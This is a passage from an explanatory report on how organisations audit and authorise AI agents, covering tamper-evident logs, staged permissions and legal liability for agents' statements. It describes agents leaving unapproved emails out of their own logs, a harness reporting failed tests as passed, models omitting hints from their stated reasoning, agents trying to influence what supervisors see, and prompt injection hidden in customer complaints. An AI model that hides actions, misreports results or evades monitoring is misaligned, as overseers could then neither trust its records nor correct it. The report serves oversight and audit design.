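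Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that none of these can substitute for another. The enforcement point might allow the price cut just before the pricing system fails, leaving the kettle at £40 even though the agent was authorised to change the price. Or the price history might show a cut that nobody authorised.

The action that ran may also differ from the one someone authorised. Their prototype creates a cryptographic proof for one request, with a single-use number that prevents anyone from reusing an old authorisation. But tying the proof to what the software then executes remains an open problem. The retailer can catch some mismatches by comparing the values in the manager's approval with those in the price history. If she approved £35 and the history shows £3.50, something went wrong after her decision.

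### Turning a statement into a checkable claim

Companies often describe their controls in a single sentence, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't specify a policy version, period or records. Their example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents in a folder and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example doesn't measure how often agents break such a rule or how well the method works.

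The firm has to settle four things before anyone examines the records, so that it can't choose a test to suit the result:

| Element | The claim about March |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment needs a grant that names its recipient and contains the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
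| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. Every external email must pass through the gateway. |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim. Evidence that the records cover every email, and that each email complied, supports it. Otherwise the claim is undecidable. |

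This claim is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, even though an agent can disclose a secret in the message text. It also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. If the firm tests the narrower claim, it should also publish it, because a customer who read "every external email" would expect more.

### The evidence in five states

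At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows that the agent can email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. It contains no record of what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim is true.

The auditor then receives all three logs and checks an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. The gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it calculated from the attachment matches that of the approved attachment. The same grant appears in the agent's log. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

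An email went to a press address on 6 March. Neither the agent's log nor the server's log contains a grant for it. The agent's log does contain a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat window, but the agent's own interface recorded that confirmation, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, the email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim. The verdict doesn't establish whether Alvarez intended to send the email, which may well be the case, or who is legally responsible.

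For another email, the agent's log has neither a grant nor a linking identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have contained a valid grant, so this email is undecidable, and reporting it as a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

Finally, the auditor checks the agent's log for tampering. The log's signature and hash chain are valid, but it lists three external emails with attachments, and the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The log may have omitted an email, or the agent may have sent it by a route that the log doesn't cover. If the account is shared, a person might have sent the email instead. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only if the agent sent it. The email therefore stays undecidable until another record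 identifies the sender, such as a gateway log that names the program that sent each message.

### Why one exception is enough

The claim covers every email, so the one to the press address contradicts it even if half the other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because a single unseen violation would make it false.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved third email and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both, but the claim is true only in the first, so nobody can tell from that log alone whether it is true. The gateway's log would contain the third email, so it could distinguish the two histories.

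Their proofs assume that the gateway and the authorization server accurately record what passes through them, and that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter those records. In practice, someone has to check both assumptions. The gateway also can't record an email sent from a personal account, because the email never passes through it.

Auditors often check a sample instead of every item, a case Zhao and colleagues don't address. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm's agent sent 1,000 such emails and that a random sample of 60 all complied. The auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 50 of the 1,000 emails (5%) lacked a grant. That may be good enough for the firm, but it would have to claim that at least 95% of the emails had a grant, instead of every email.

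The retailer probably already has some independent records, such as the pricing system's change history and the mail provider's delivery log. They count as independent only if the team that runs the agent can't edit them. Each night, a program could compare them with the agent's log in both directions. A price change without an entry in the agent's log would point to an omission or to somebody else using the account. An entry without a price change would point to a failed call or a false entry. The program should compare individual entries as well as totals, because one omitted change and one invented change would cancel out in the totals.

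### How hash chains and signatures work

A hash chain protects entries that are already in a log. A program calculates a hash from the first entry, then a second hash from the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in the same way:

hash *n* = H(entry *n*, hash *n* − 1),

where H is the function that turns data into a hash. For three price changes, the chain might look like this (the values are illustrative, and real hashes are much longer):

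| Entry | Change | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle, £40 to £35 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pan, £60 to £52 | 7c1e | b094 |
| 3 | Ladle, £6.00 to £5.90 | b094 | 2fd8 |

Suppose somebody tries to hide the large cut to the pan by changing the second entry to £57, a cut that would have needed no approval. The altered entry no longer produces the hash b094, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. To avoid this, the forger has to replace the second hash and every later one, which anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do quickly.

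A digital signature makes a hash-chained log harder to forge. The signer uses a private key to calculate a code from the latest hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A forger without the private key can't sign an altered chain. But if the agent's host signs its own log, whoever controls the host can rewrite the log and sign it again.

The retailer can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as a public timestamping service, every hour. This checkpoint reveals any later change to the entries it covers, including their removal from the end of the log. The chain alone would not reveal that removal, because the first two entries still form a valid chain when the third is gone. Someone can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint if they act before the next one.

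None of these measures reveals an action that was never recorded. If the agent also halved the price of a casserole dish and the host wrote nothing down, the chain would still link the kettle entry correctly to the ladle entry, the signature would be valid and the checkpoint would match. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the host assigns the numbers, because it would give the ladle number 3 as if the casserole dish change had never happened. If the pricing system assigned the numbers, the missing entry would leave a visible gap.

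Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on a scale that runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Even a signed log can omit a crucial event.

### A test with false records

In *Hearsay*, a preprint from September 2026, Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this with real agent software. They took a coding agent called aider and added a hash chain to the log that its host (which they call a harness) keeps. In 14 runs, they made the host leave one of the model's replies out of the log. In another 14, they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

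They also kept a second log outside the host, which recorded every message between the host and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the two logs in both directions to find replies missing from the host's log and sentences invented in it. The comparison found all 28.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for the comparison before running three agents on another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exceptions they had named beforehand. Further exceptions reduced the false alarms to one. A company that builds such a comparison should therefore expect to adjust it to its own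 logs before the alarms are reliable.

An outside log of messages can also repeat the host's errors. If the host sends the model the same false information that it writes in its own log, the outside log will contain it too. Dai and colleagues had a host report failed software tests as passed, and the record of messages contained the false result. A separate record of processes showed the failure in all 11 runs in which tests had failed. Similarly, if the retailer's host wrongly reported to the model that a price change had succeeded, a copy of their messages wouldn't reveal the error, but the pricing system's history would.

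Logs can also lose content without anyone tampering with them. Dai and colleagues found that in 19 of 28 runs, the logs of an unmodified SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, were missing tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the host rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

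Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log to compare it with. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, one model recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, three to a log, recognised 37% of the altered logs by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the outside log themselves. Such a log is independent of the agent's software, but the company that operates the agent could alter both. To check their log, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched exactly. The retailer could ask its model provider whether the provider keeps such copies and for how long.

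### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

When someone asks an agent to explain an action after an incident, as PocketOS's founder did, the model writes a new answer from whatever is in its input at that point. It has no stored record of why it chose the action, and if the host has dropped some messages, it has to answer without them.

The wording of a question also affects the answer, as Järviniemi and colleagues found when they questioned Mythos 5 and other models. An investigator may get a confession by asking "Why did you break the rule?" but an excuse by asking "Did you misunderstand the rule?"

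Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because hindsight can't influence it. But that reasoning may be incomplete. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models that used a hint to answer a question often didn't mention the hint in their written reasoning.

Investigators may also give an agent's words too much weight without noticing. In the *Hearsay* experiments, three models read agents' logs and quoted the passages that supported their conclusions. Their labels overstated the share of these passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. When one of the models read logs containing invented sentences and was asked only for an account of the run, it presented the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. If the retailer uses a model to summarise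 an incident, the summary should mark which statements come from the agent and which from another system.

An explanation is still useful as a lead. At PocketOS, for example, an investigator could check whether anything in the agent's input suggested that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

### Retention, privacy and access

A detailed log is a second copy of the data it describes. If the retailer stored the full text of every email and order lookup, the log would contain most of its customer list, perhaps long after the retailer had deleted the original records. Nian and colleagues therefore treat privacy as a limit on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence.

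Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields that the decision rule needs. To check the March claim, the gateway needs the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not the attachment. The retailer could log the hash of each email and leave the text in the email system. A plain hash doesn't hide a short or predictable value such as a phone number, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The retailer can prevent this by adding a random secret value to the data before hashing it.

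This arrangement also helps when a customer asks the retailer to erase her details. Deleting them from an entry in a hash chain would break the chain. If the chain contains only the protected hash, the retailer can delete the details and the secret value, which are stored separately, without breaking the chain.

How long to keep a log depends on how late a dispute may arise. If a customer can complain about a price six months after buying, a log that the retailer deletes after 30 days will usually be gone. All the records needed for a claim have to be kept equally long. Keeping the agent's log for a year does little good if the mail provider deletes its delivery records after a month, because nobody can check the agent's log for omissions without them. Storage is less of an obstacle. For the runs on the third vendor's model, Dai and colleagues' outside log needed at least 1.08 times the space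 of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times that space in the form they stored it.

Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to have well-defined permissions for internal reviewers and outside auditors. The retailer might let the team that runs the agent read its log but not change it, and give an auditor access only to the cases under review. The retailer should also record who reads the log. The agent only needs to be able to add entries. If it could read the whole log, it might disclose other customers' details or follow hostile instructions in an old email.

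A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An auditor could use one to confirm that a request satisfied a policy without seeing the customer's information. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández uses such a proof, but it implements only part of their design, and ordinary access restrictions will be easier for a small retailer to manage.

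### The logging standards

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems, and two standards in preparation are meant to support that requirement. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems and a common way to structure the information. Voting on its draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), ended on 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, and it was still at that stage in September. The catalogue entry for the European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards), gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date.

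The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers which events to log, log storage and retention, and the protection and privacy of logs. The events include hazardous situations and possible substantial changes to a system. The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so a retailer that buys its agent would meet most of these requirements through its supplier. In late September, Zhao and colleagues found its status listed as "Under Approval".

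Neither logging standard was final at that point. The first standard the European Commission has officially recognised under the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

An IETF working group is also drafting rules for agents, called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of that work, requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same, because audit records depend on it. AIMS also requires tamper-evident audit records, and it doesn't accept a confirmation in an agent's interface as authorization by itself. However, Zhao and colleagues note that its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. If the retailer recorded only those seven fields, an investigator could see that the agent asked to change a price, but not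 what price it asked for.

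## How should an agent gain or lose permission to act?

The pricing manager can use the records of what the agent has done to decide what it may do next. Suppose she wants it to make small price cuts without her approval. She could test it in four stages, each of which gives the agent a little more freedom (the 2% limit is illustrative):

| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer measures | Who approves the next stage |
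|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Proposes prices for last year's complaints, using a copy of the data | Wrong prices, what they would have cost, and attempts to use forbidden tools | Pricing manager |
| Live recommendations | Proposes a price for each new complaint while staff decide without seeing it | Disagreements with staff, and who was right | Pricing manager |
| Action with approval | Prepares each change for her to release | Changes she corrects or refuses, failed calls, and planted errors she misses | Pricing manager and finance director |
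| Action within small limits | Makes cuts of up to 2% on slow-selling products | Errors in a random sample, and how long they went unnoticed | Both, for every higher limit |

The finance director signs from the third stage on because the pricing manager, who saves time with each expansion, shouldn't be the only judge of it. The World Economic Forum also wants two signatures before an agent goes live, one from the owner of the deployment and one from a separate owner of the risk. It wants companies to set the pass marks before they test, so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results. Its playbook includes no suggested sample sizes or error rates.

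The agent can replay hundreds of old complaints in an afternoon, but the retailer first has to restore the data as they stood when each complaint arrived. Otherwise, an order might already show the £5 refund that a colleague issued later, and the agent could copy the answer. Replay also can't show how a customer would have replied to a new question.

In the second stage, staff have to decide before they see the agent's proposal. Otherwise automation bias will raise the agreement rate without making the agent any better.

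### Agreeing with staff and being right

Suppose, for illustration, that each complaint has one right answer, that the staff are wrong on 2% of complaints, and that the agent disagrees with them on 3%. The agreement rate is then 97%, but the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. It is 1% if the agent was right every time the staff were wrong, and 5% if it repeated all their mistakes and was also wrong in every disagreement.

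To tell these apart, the retailer can ask a colleague to judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. She should also judge a random sample of the agreements, because shared mistakes appear only there. Shared mistakes are especially likely if the agent's instructions include past staff decisions as examples.

### How much a clean record supports

The 3/*n* rule for a record without errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it handles *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

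(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher error rate, the retailer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

| Clean independent cases | Error rate supported | Time at 400 price changes a day | Time at one deletion a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% | Less than a day | Almost 6 years |
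| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | 7.5 days | Almost 58 years |
| 300,000 | Below about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | About 2 years | Over 5,700 years |

A good record alone therefore can't justify letting the agent delete production data. If a wrong deletion costs £2 million, even an error rate of one in 100,000 leaves an expected loss of £20 per deletion. If the retailer makes deletions recoverable, so that a wrong one costs £2,000, an error rate of 1% gives the same expected loss. The retailer then needs only 300 error-free cases as evidence, instead of 300,000. It could run 300,000 deletions on a test system within days, but the results would only cover situations that someone had thought to test.

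Requiring a perfect record can also exclude an agent that meets the target. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, well below the 1% target, still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases. The retailer can allow for a mistake by running a larger test, since one error in about 475 cases supports roughly the same 1% bound as none in 300. It has to choose the size of the test in advance, because a team that restarts the count after each mistake will eventually get 300 cases without an error.

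Trying many versions causes a similar problem. If the retailer tests 20 versions of the instructions, each on 300 fresh cases, and all of them have a true error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one version makes no errors. The retailer should test the winning version again on new cases.

### Why the evidence is usually weaker

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future work, and that someone notices every error. The last assumption fails if the pricing manager's approvals are the only check. If she catches 70% of errors, 300 cases in which she found none give an upper bound of about 1.4% on the error rate, and if she catches 14%, the bound rises to about 7%.

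Errors that occur together reduce the number of independent cases. Suppose that 300 correct price changes came from five suppliers' lists, with 60 products on each. If the agent reads a list either entirely correctly or entirely wrongly, the retailer has seen five cases, and the upper bound is 45%. When the errors on a list are only partly related, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

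effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly the errors within a group go together, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 price changes are worth about 43 independent cases, and the bound is about 7%.

The choice of cases matters too. A team preparing a replay may leave out complaints with missing records, which are often the hardest. Even a random sample can contain too few cases of a rare type. If only three of the 300 involved a promotion, three clean results don't rule out an error rate as high as 63% on promotions. Conditions also change, so a test in July won't include conditions like those during the November sales.

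The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because three hundred honest emails don't show how the agent responds to a dishonest one. A fraudster could also send ordinary complaints while the agent may cut prices by only 2%, then attack once it may cut them by 20%. The retailer has to test the agent against attacks separately, and it should set the limit by how much it could afford to lose if one succeeded.

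Once the agent acts within limits, nobody reviews most of its changes, so the retailer needs to check a random sample to keep its evidence current. Ten checks a day produce 300 cases a month. The retailer could decide in advance to withdraw permission if a month's sample contains two or more errors. An agent with an error rate of 2% would then lose permission in 98% of months, and one with an error rate of 0.1% in about 4%.

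### What should reopen a permission

Test results describe one version of the agent, doing one job under certain conditions. When any of these changes, someone has to decide how much of the evidence still counts. For the retailer, the rules might be:

| Event | Why the old evidence may not count | What the agent may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | The results describe the old version | Act with approval, once it has passed the replay again |
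| New tool | Nobody has tested it together with the existing tools | Continue its old tasks without access to the new tool |
| Changed business process | The right answer may now be different | Recommend, while staff correct the test cases |
| Incident or near miss | The error rate or the possible loss may be higher than anyone thought | Nothing of that kind until someone finds the cause |
| Departure of the owner | Nobody answers for the permission | Act with the deputy's approval until a new owner signs |

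Even a small edit to the instructions counts as a new version, because one sentence can change how a model behaves. The retailer can keep its replay cases and rerun them after each edit, which costs little. Where the provider allows it, the retailer should also lock the model version in its contract or settings. Otherwise the provider may replace the model without the retailer's agreement.

The World Economic Forum's playbook lists most of these triggers and adds drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour or its surroundings. Companies should repeat the original tests at regular intervals to detect it. Some behaviour calls for immediate containment, such as collecting credentials the agent doesn't need or trying to influence what its supervisors see. The playbook requires every agent to have a named owner, but its triggers don't include the owner's departure.

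An agent can also lose permission for a single action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets users approve some commands in advance, but automatic monitoring can still send a suspicious one back for approval. The law firm Rajah & Tann describes this in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, its summary of Singapore's revised framework, to which one of the firm's lawyers contributed.

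When the retailer retires the agent altogether, it has to cancel the agent's credentials, have someone take over the open complaints, and stop scheduled programs that still depend on the agent's output.

### Tying authority to current evidence

People may forget to review a permission or not notice that something relevant has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes software that recalculates an agent's authority whenever the evidence supporting that authority no longer applies. This evidence includes test results, monitoring reports and approvals.

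Under the proposal, evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. It is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired, and applicable if current conditions match those under which it holds. For example, a test from July remains a valid record of how the agent handled complaints that month, but it may not apply during a November sale.

For the retailer's price changes, the mechanism would work like this:

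1. The pricing manager sets a ceiling, say cuts of up to 5%. Nothing the agent learns or proves can raise it.
2. The retailer records what each test depends on, such as release 14 of the agent and a week without promotions.
3. When a promotion starts, the software finds that the test no longer applies, so the claim that the agent prices reliably has lost its support.
4. The manager's policy states what follows. For example, every cut now needs her approval.
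5. Because the agent's authority has changed, the software increases a version number. The enforcement point then refuses any price change that carries the old number, even one that was waiting in a queue with a valid authorization.

Without the last step, a program that processes the queue might treat the waiting change as already approved. An ordinary change of rules does not always prevent this.

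The paper tests the mechanism with a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and policy allowed the agent live orders of up to $10,000. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the agent's evaluation, the software removed its permission to trade live. The agent could then only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, although its model, tools and credentials had not changed. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's earlier authority.

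In other tests, replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gateway rejected an order authorised before conditions changed, and the simulated broker never received it. Under a second policy, written for a principal who accepts more risk, live trading continued after the same loss of evidence, with a $5,000 limit. A person therefore still has to decide how much evidence is enough and write that into the policy.

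These results show that the program follows its rules in one simulated setting. The tests set the market conditions directly, so they don't show whether a monitor would notice a real disruption in time. The software also reacts only to dependencies that someone has recorded. If nobody recorded that July's test contained no promotions, the agent would keep its authority in November. The paper describes raising an agent's authority step by step as evidence accumulates, but tests only reduction and recovery.

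The retailer could adopt the central idea without building the whole system. Its enforcement point already checks the grant before every price change. If each grant also listed the agent's release, its tools and the dates of planned promotions, the same check could trigger an approval request when any of these no longer matched.

Restoring an agent's limits automatically needs more care than the trading example suggests. When a promotion ends, the agent can have its limits back because July's test applies again. After an incident, a person should decide whether to restore them, because a week without another incident doesn't show that anyone has fixed the cause.

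### How organisations have staged autonomy

In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, IMDA describes three ways to expand an agent's use: to more people, to more tools and systems, or to riskier tasks. The published examples mostly use the first two.

GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without external tools. According to Rajah & Tann's summary, GovTech used that time to build central logging and a safe way to connect approved tools, test its guardrails against attacks, and reduce the burden on the people approving actions. The summary doesn't say how long the phase lasted, how many errors occurred, or what standard the agents had to meet.

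The Singapore bank DBS gave more staff access to its AI agents but left the decisions with staff. The agents still produce only first drafts of credit assessments of corporate clients, a job the bank divides into more than 70 tasks, and the drafts are then reviewed. WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026) reports that DBS went from a pilot with 150 participants to about 1,500 staff, and hopes to cut the time spent on this work by almost a third. Having more users will expose rarer mistakes in the drafts.

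Dayos, the automation company that replaced its helpdesk software with an agent, sorted its tickets by risk instead of moving the agent through stages. The lowest-risk tier holds 60% of tickets, but published descriptions of it disagree. Rajah & Tann call it fully automated, with an audit every two weeks. Dayos's press release, carried by CIO Dive (2026), describes a "propose-confirm loop", so someone may have to confirm each action, perhaps the employee who asked for it. A later announcement, *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement* (Vietnam Investment Review), says the agent resolves 60% of the tickets in that tier on its own. If both percentages are right, the agent handles 36% of all tickets alone.

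These accounts show that organisations can introduce agents gradually, but not whether they waited for enough evidence or ever withdrew a permission from an agent. None of the accounts includes an error rate before or after an expansion.

### Slow expansion or permanent growth?

Waiting for more evidence before letting an agent act without review costs money. Suppose that a mistake on 200 of the retailer's 400 daily price requests would cost only £20 each. If 1% of requests contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of errors, a £1.50 review prevents an average of 14 pence in losses. Each extra month of reviewing these requests therefore costs the retailer about £8,200 net (all figures are illustrative).

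Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at DBS, still sees a reason to wait. He told Computer Weekly that agents' capabilities are improving "for argument's sake" five times as fast as the means of controlling them, and he wants to "close this gap before we allow autonomy". The ratio is only illustrative. A company that waits for every control to mature could also wait indefinitely. His argument is strong when an agent would make a bank's credit decisions, but weak when it would change the price of a ladle by a few pence.

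The opposite risk is that an agent gains permissions but never loses them. The savings from a new permission appear every month, while the loss it makes possible may not appear for years. Suppose a permission saves the retailer £12,000 a year but carries a 5% annual chance of a £500,000 loss. The average loss is £25,000 a year, more than twice the saving, yet in 19 years out of 20 the permission looks like a success. People then have little reason to propose removing it, and they can cite each year without a loss as a reason to extend it.

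The retailer can counter this by letting every permission lapse after, say, six months unless its owners renew it with recent evidence. It can also drop permissions that the agent hasn't used, since they add risk without any benefit. Raising a limit should take two signatures, but any of the managers should be able to lower one alone, because a mistaken reduction usually adds only a few days of extra reviews, while a mistaken increase can do far more harm. Small, recoverable price changes can therefore move through the stages in weeks, as long as the retailer can reverse each step as easily as it made it.

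Reversing a step also requires people who can do the work. Singapore's framework, as Rajah & Tann summarise it, warns that staff may lose their skills as agents take over more functions, and asks organisations to keep them trained. The pricing manager may leave a faulty agent running if her team is too out of practice to take over its work. Working without the agent one day a month would keep the team in practice and show her how long the work takes.

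## Who is legally responsible for an agent's actions?

The retailer can lower its agent's limits in a minute, but its customers won't know. Suppose the retailer's rules require a member of staff to approve any promise of money, but the agent emails a customer promising her a £50 refund and the enforcement point fails to hold the email. The customer has never seen the rule, and the email came from the retailer's address. A court would probably give more weight to what the retailer had led her to believe than to its internal rule.

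### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who can change the legal position of someone else, called the principal, for example by signing a contract for them. Actual authority is what the principal has led the agent to believe he may do. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a buyer at the retailer is allowed to spend up to £5,000 but orders £8,000 of pans. He has no actual authority for the order. But if the retailer calls him its head of purchasing and has always paid for his orders, the supplier can probably still make the retailer pay.

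In the leading English case, *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director acted as managing director although the company had never appointed him. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them because its board had let him act in that role. The outsider's belief that the agent has authority must come from the principal's conduct, so a fraudster who just claims to work for the retailer can't bind it. An outsider who knows about a limit on the agent's authority can't hold the principal to a deal that exceeds it.

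An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person, so it can't owe the retailer a duty, appear in court or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody expected. On this view, the £50 email is the retailer's own, and the retailer can't argue that the AI agent exceeded its authority, because there is no second person whose authority could have been exceeded.

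Some lawyers would still apply apparent authority to AI by analogy. The result would often be the same, because contract law also depends on what the customer could reasonably believe. If she had got the agent to promise her £5,000 by hiding an instruction in her complaint, she could hardly claim she believed the retailer meant it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision issued by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal on 14 February 2024. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website stating that Air Canada didn't accept applications after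 travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

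Rivers based the decision on Air Canada's carelessness, not on a contract formed by the chatbot, so it doesn't mean that a company must keep every promise its chatbot makes. Even so, the damages gave Moffatt roughly the discount the chatbot had described. Air Canada also presented its case badly, relying on tariff terms it didn't produce and providing no information about the nature of the chatbot. A company that could prove that it had clear terms or had tested its chatbot carefully might do better.

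In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, and expected many similar cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. This link to earlier law is a better reason to take the case seriously than the tribunal's rank, because Rivers needed no new rule for AI to decide it.

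Other courts have since ruled on false statements by automated systems. On 29 February 2024, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The lack of human involvement did not excuse the service. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), a trial court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim over a false summary by ChatGPT. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the summary soon realised it was false.

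A warning is likely to help the retailer less than it helped OpenAI, because customers have more reason to believe a shop about its own refunds than a general chatbot about a stranger. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also makes what a trader tells a consumer about a service part of the contract if she takes it into account when deciding to buy. The Act covers anything said or written "on behalf of the trader", which could well include an agent's message about delivery.

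### Contracts that no person has read

An agent can also take or place orders, and United States law has covered contracts made this way for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under the act, such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. Despite the term "electronic agent", neither statute treats the program as a legal agent.

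The 1999 act also lets an individual undo her own mistake if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. It doesn't give the company a right to undo its program's mistakes. The ordinary law of mistake governs those.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, an automated system's action counts as the action of the party that uses the system to take it, unless the two parties have agreed on another way to decide whose action it is. The other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

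Suppose the retailer's agent lists the £40 kettle at 40p. A dealer who orders 300 of them should know that the price is a mistake, and under the model law he probably couldn't insist on it. If the agent lists the kettle at £35, a buyer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the retailer would bear the loss.

When software makes a contract, it can be hard to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known or believed, and upheld the trades because he had not known of any mistake. This approach works for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. But a language model may set a price in response to an email its deployer has never seen, so what a programmer believed months earlier is less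 informative.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

By the test used for the retailer, an output is only a recommendation if an authorised person decides what to do with it. European data protection law can still treat such an output as a decision. The main ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) is *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency that produced the score.

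A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it held about her, it disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders it supplied made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts automated decisions about people. The CJEU identified three conditions, all of which must hold:

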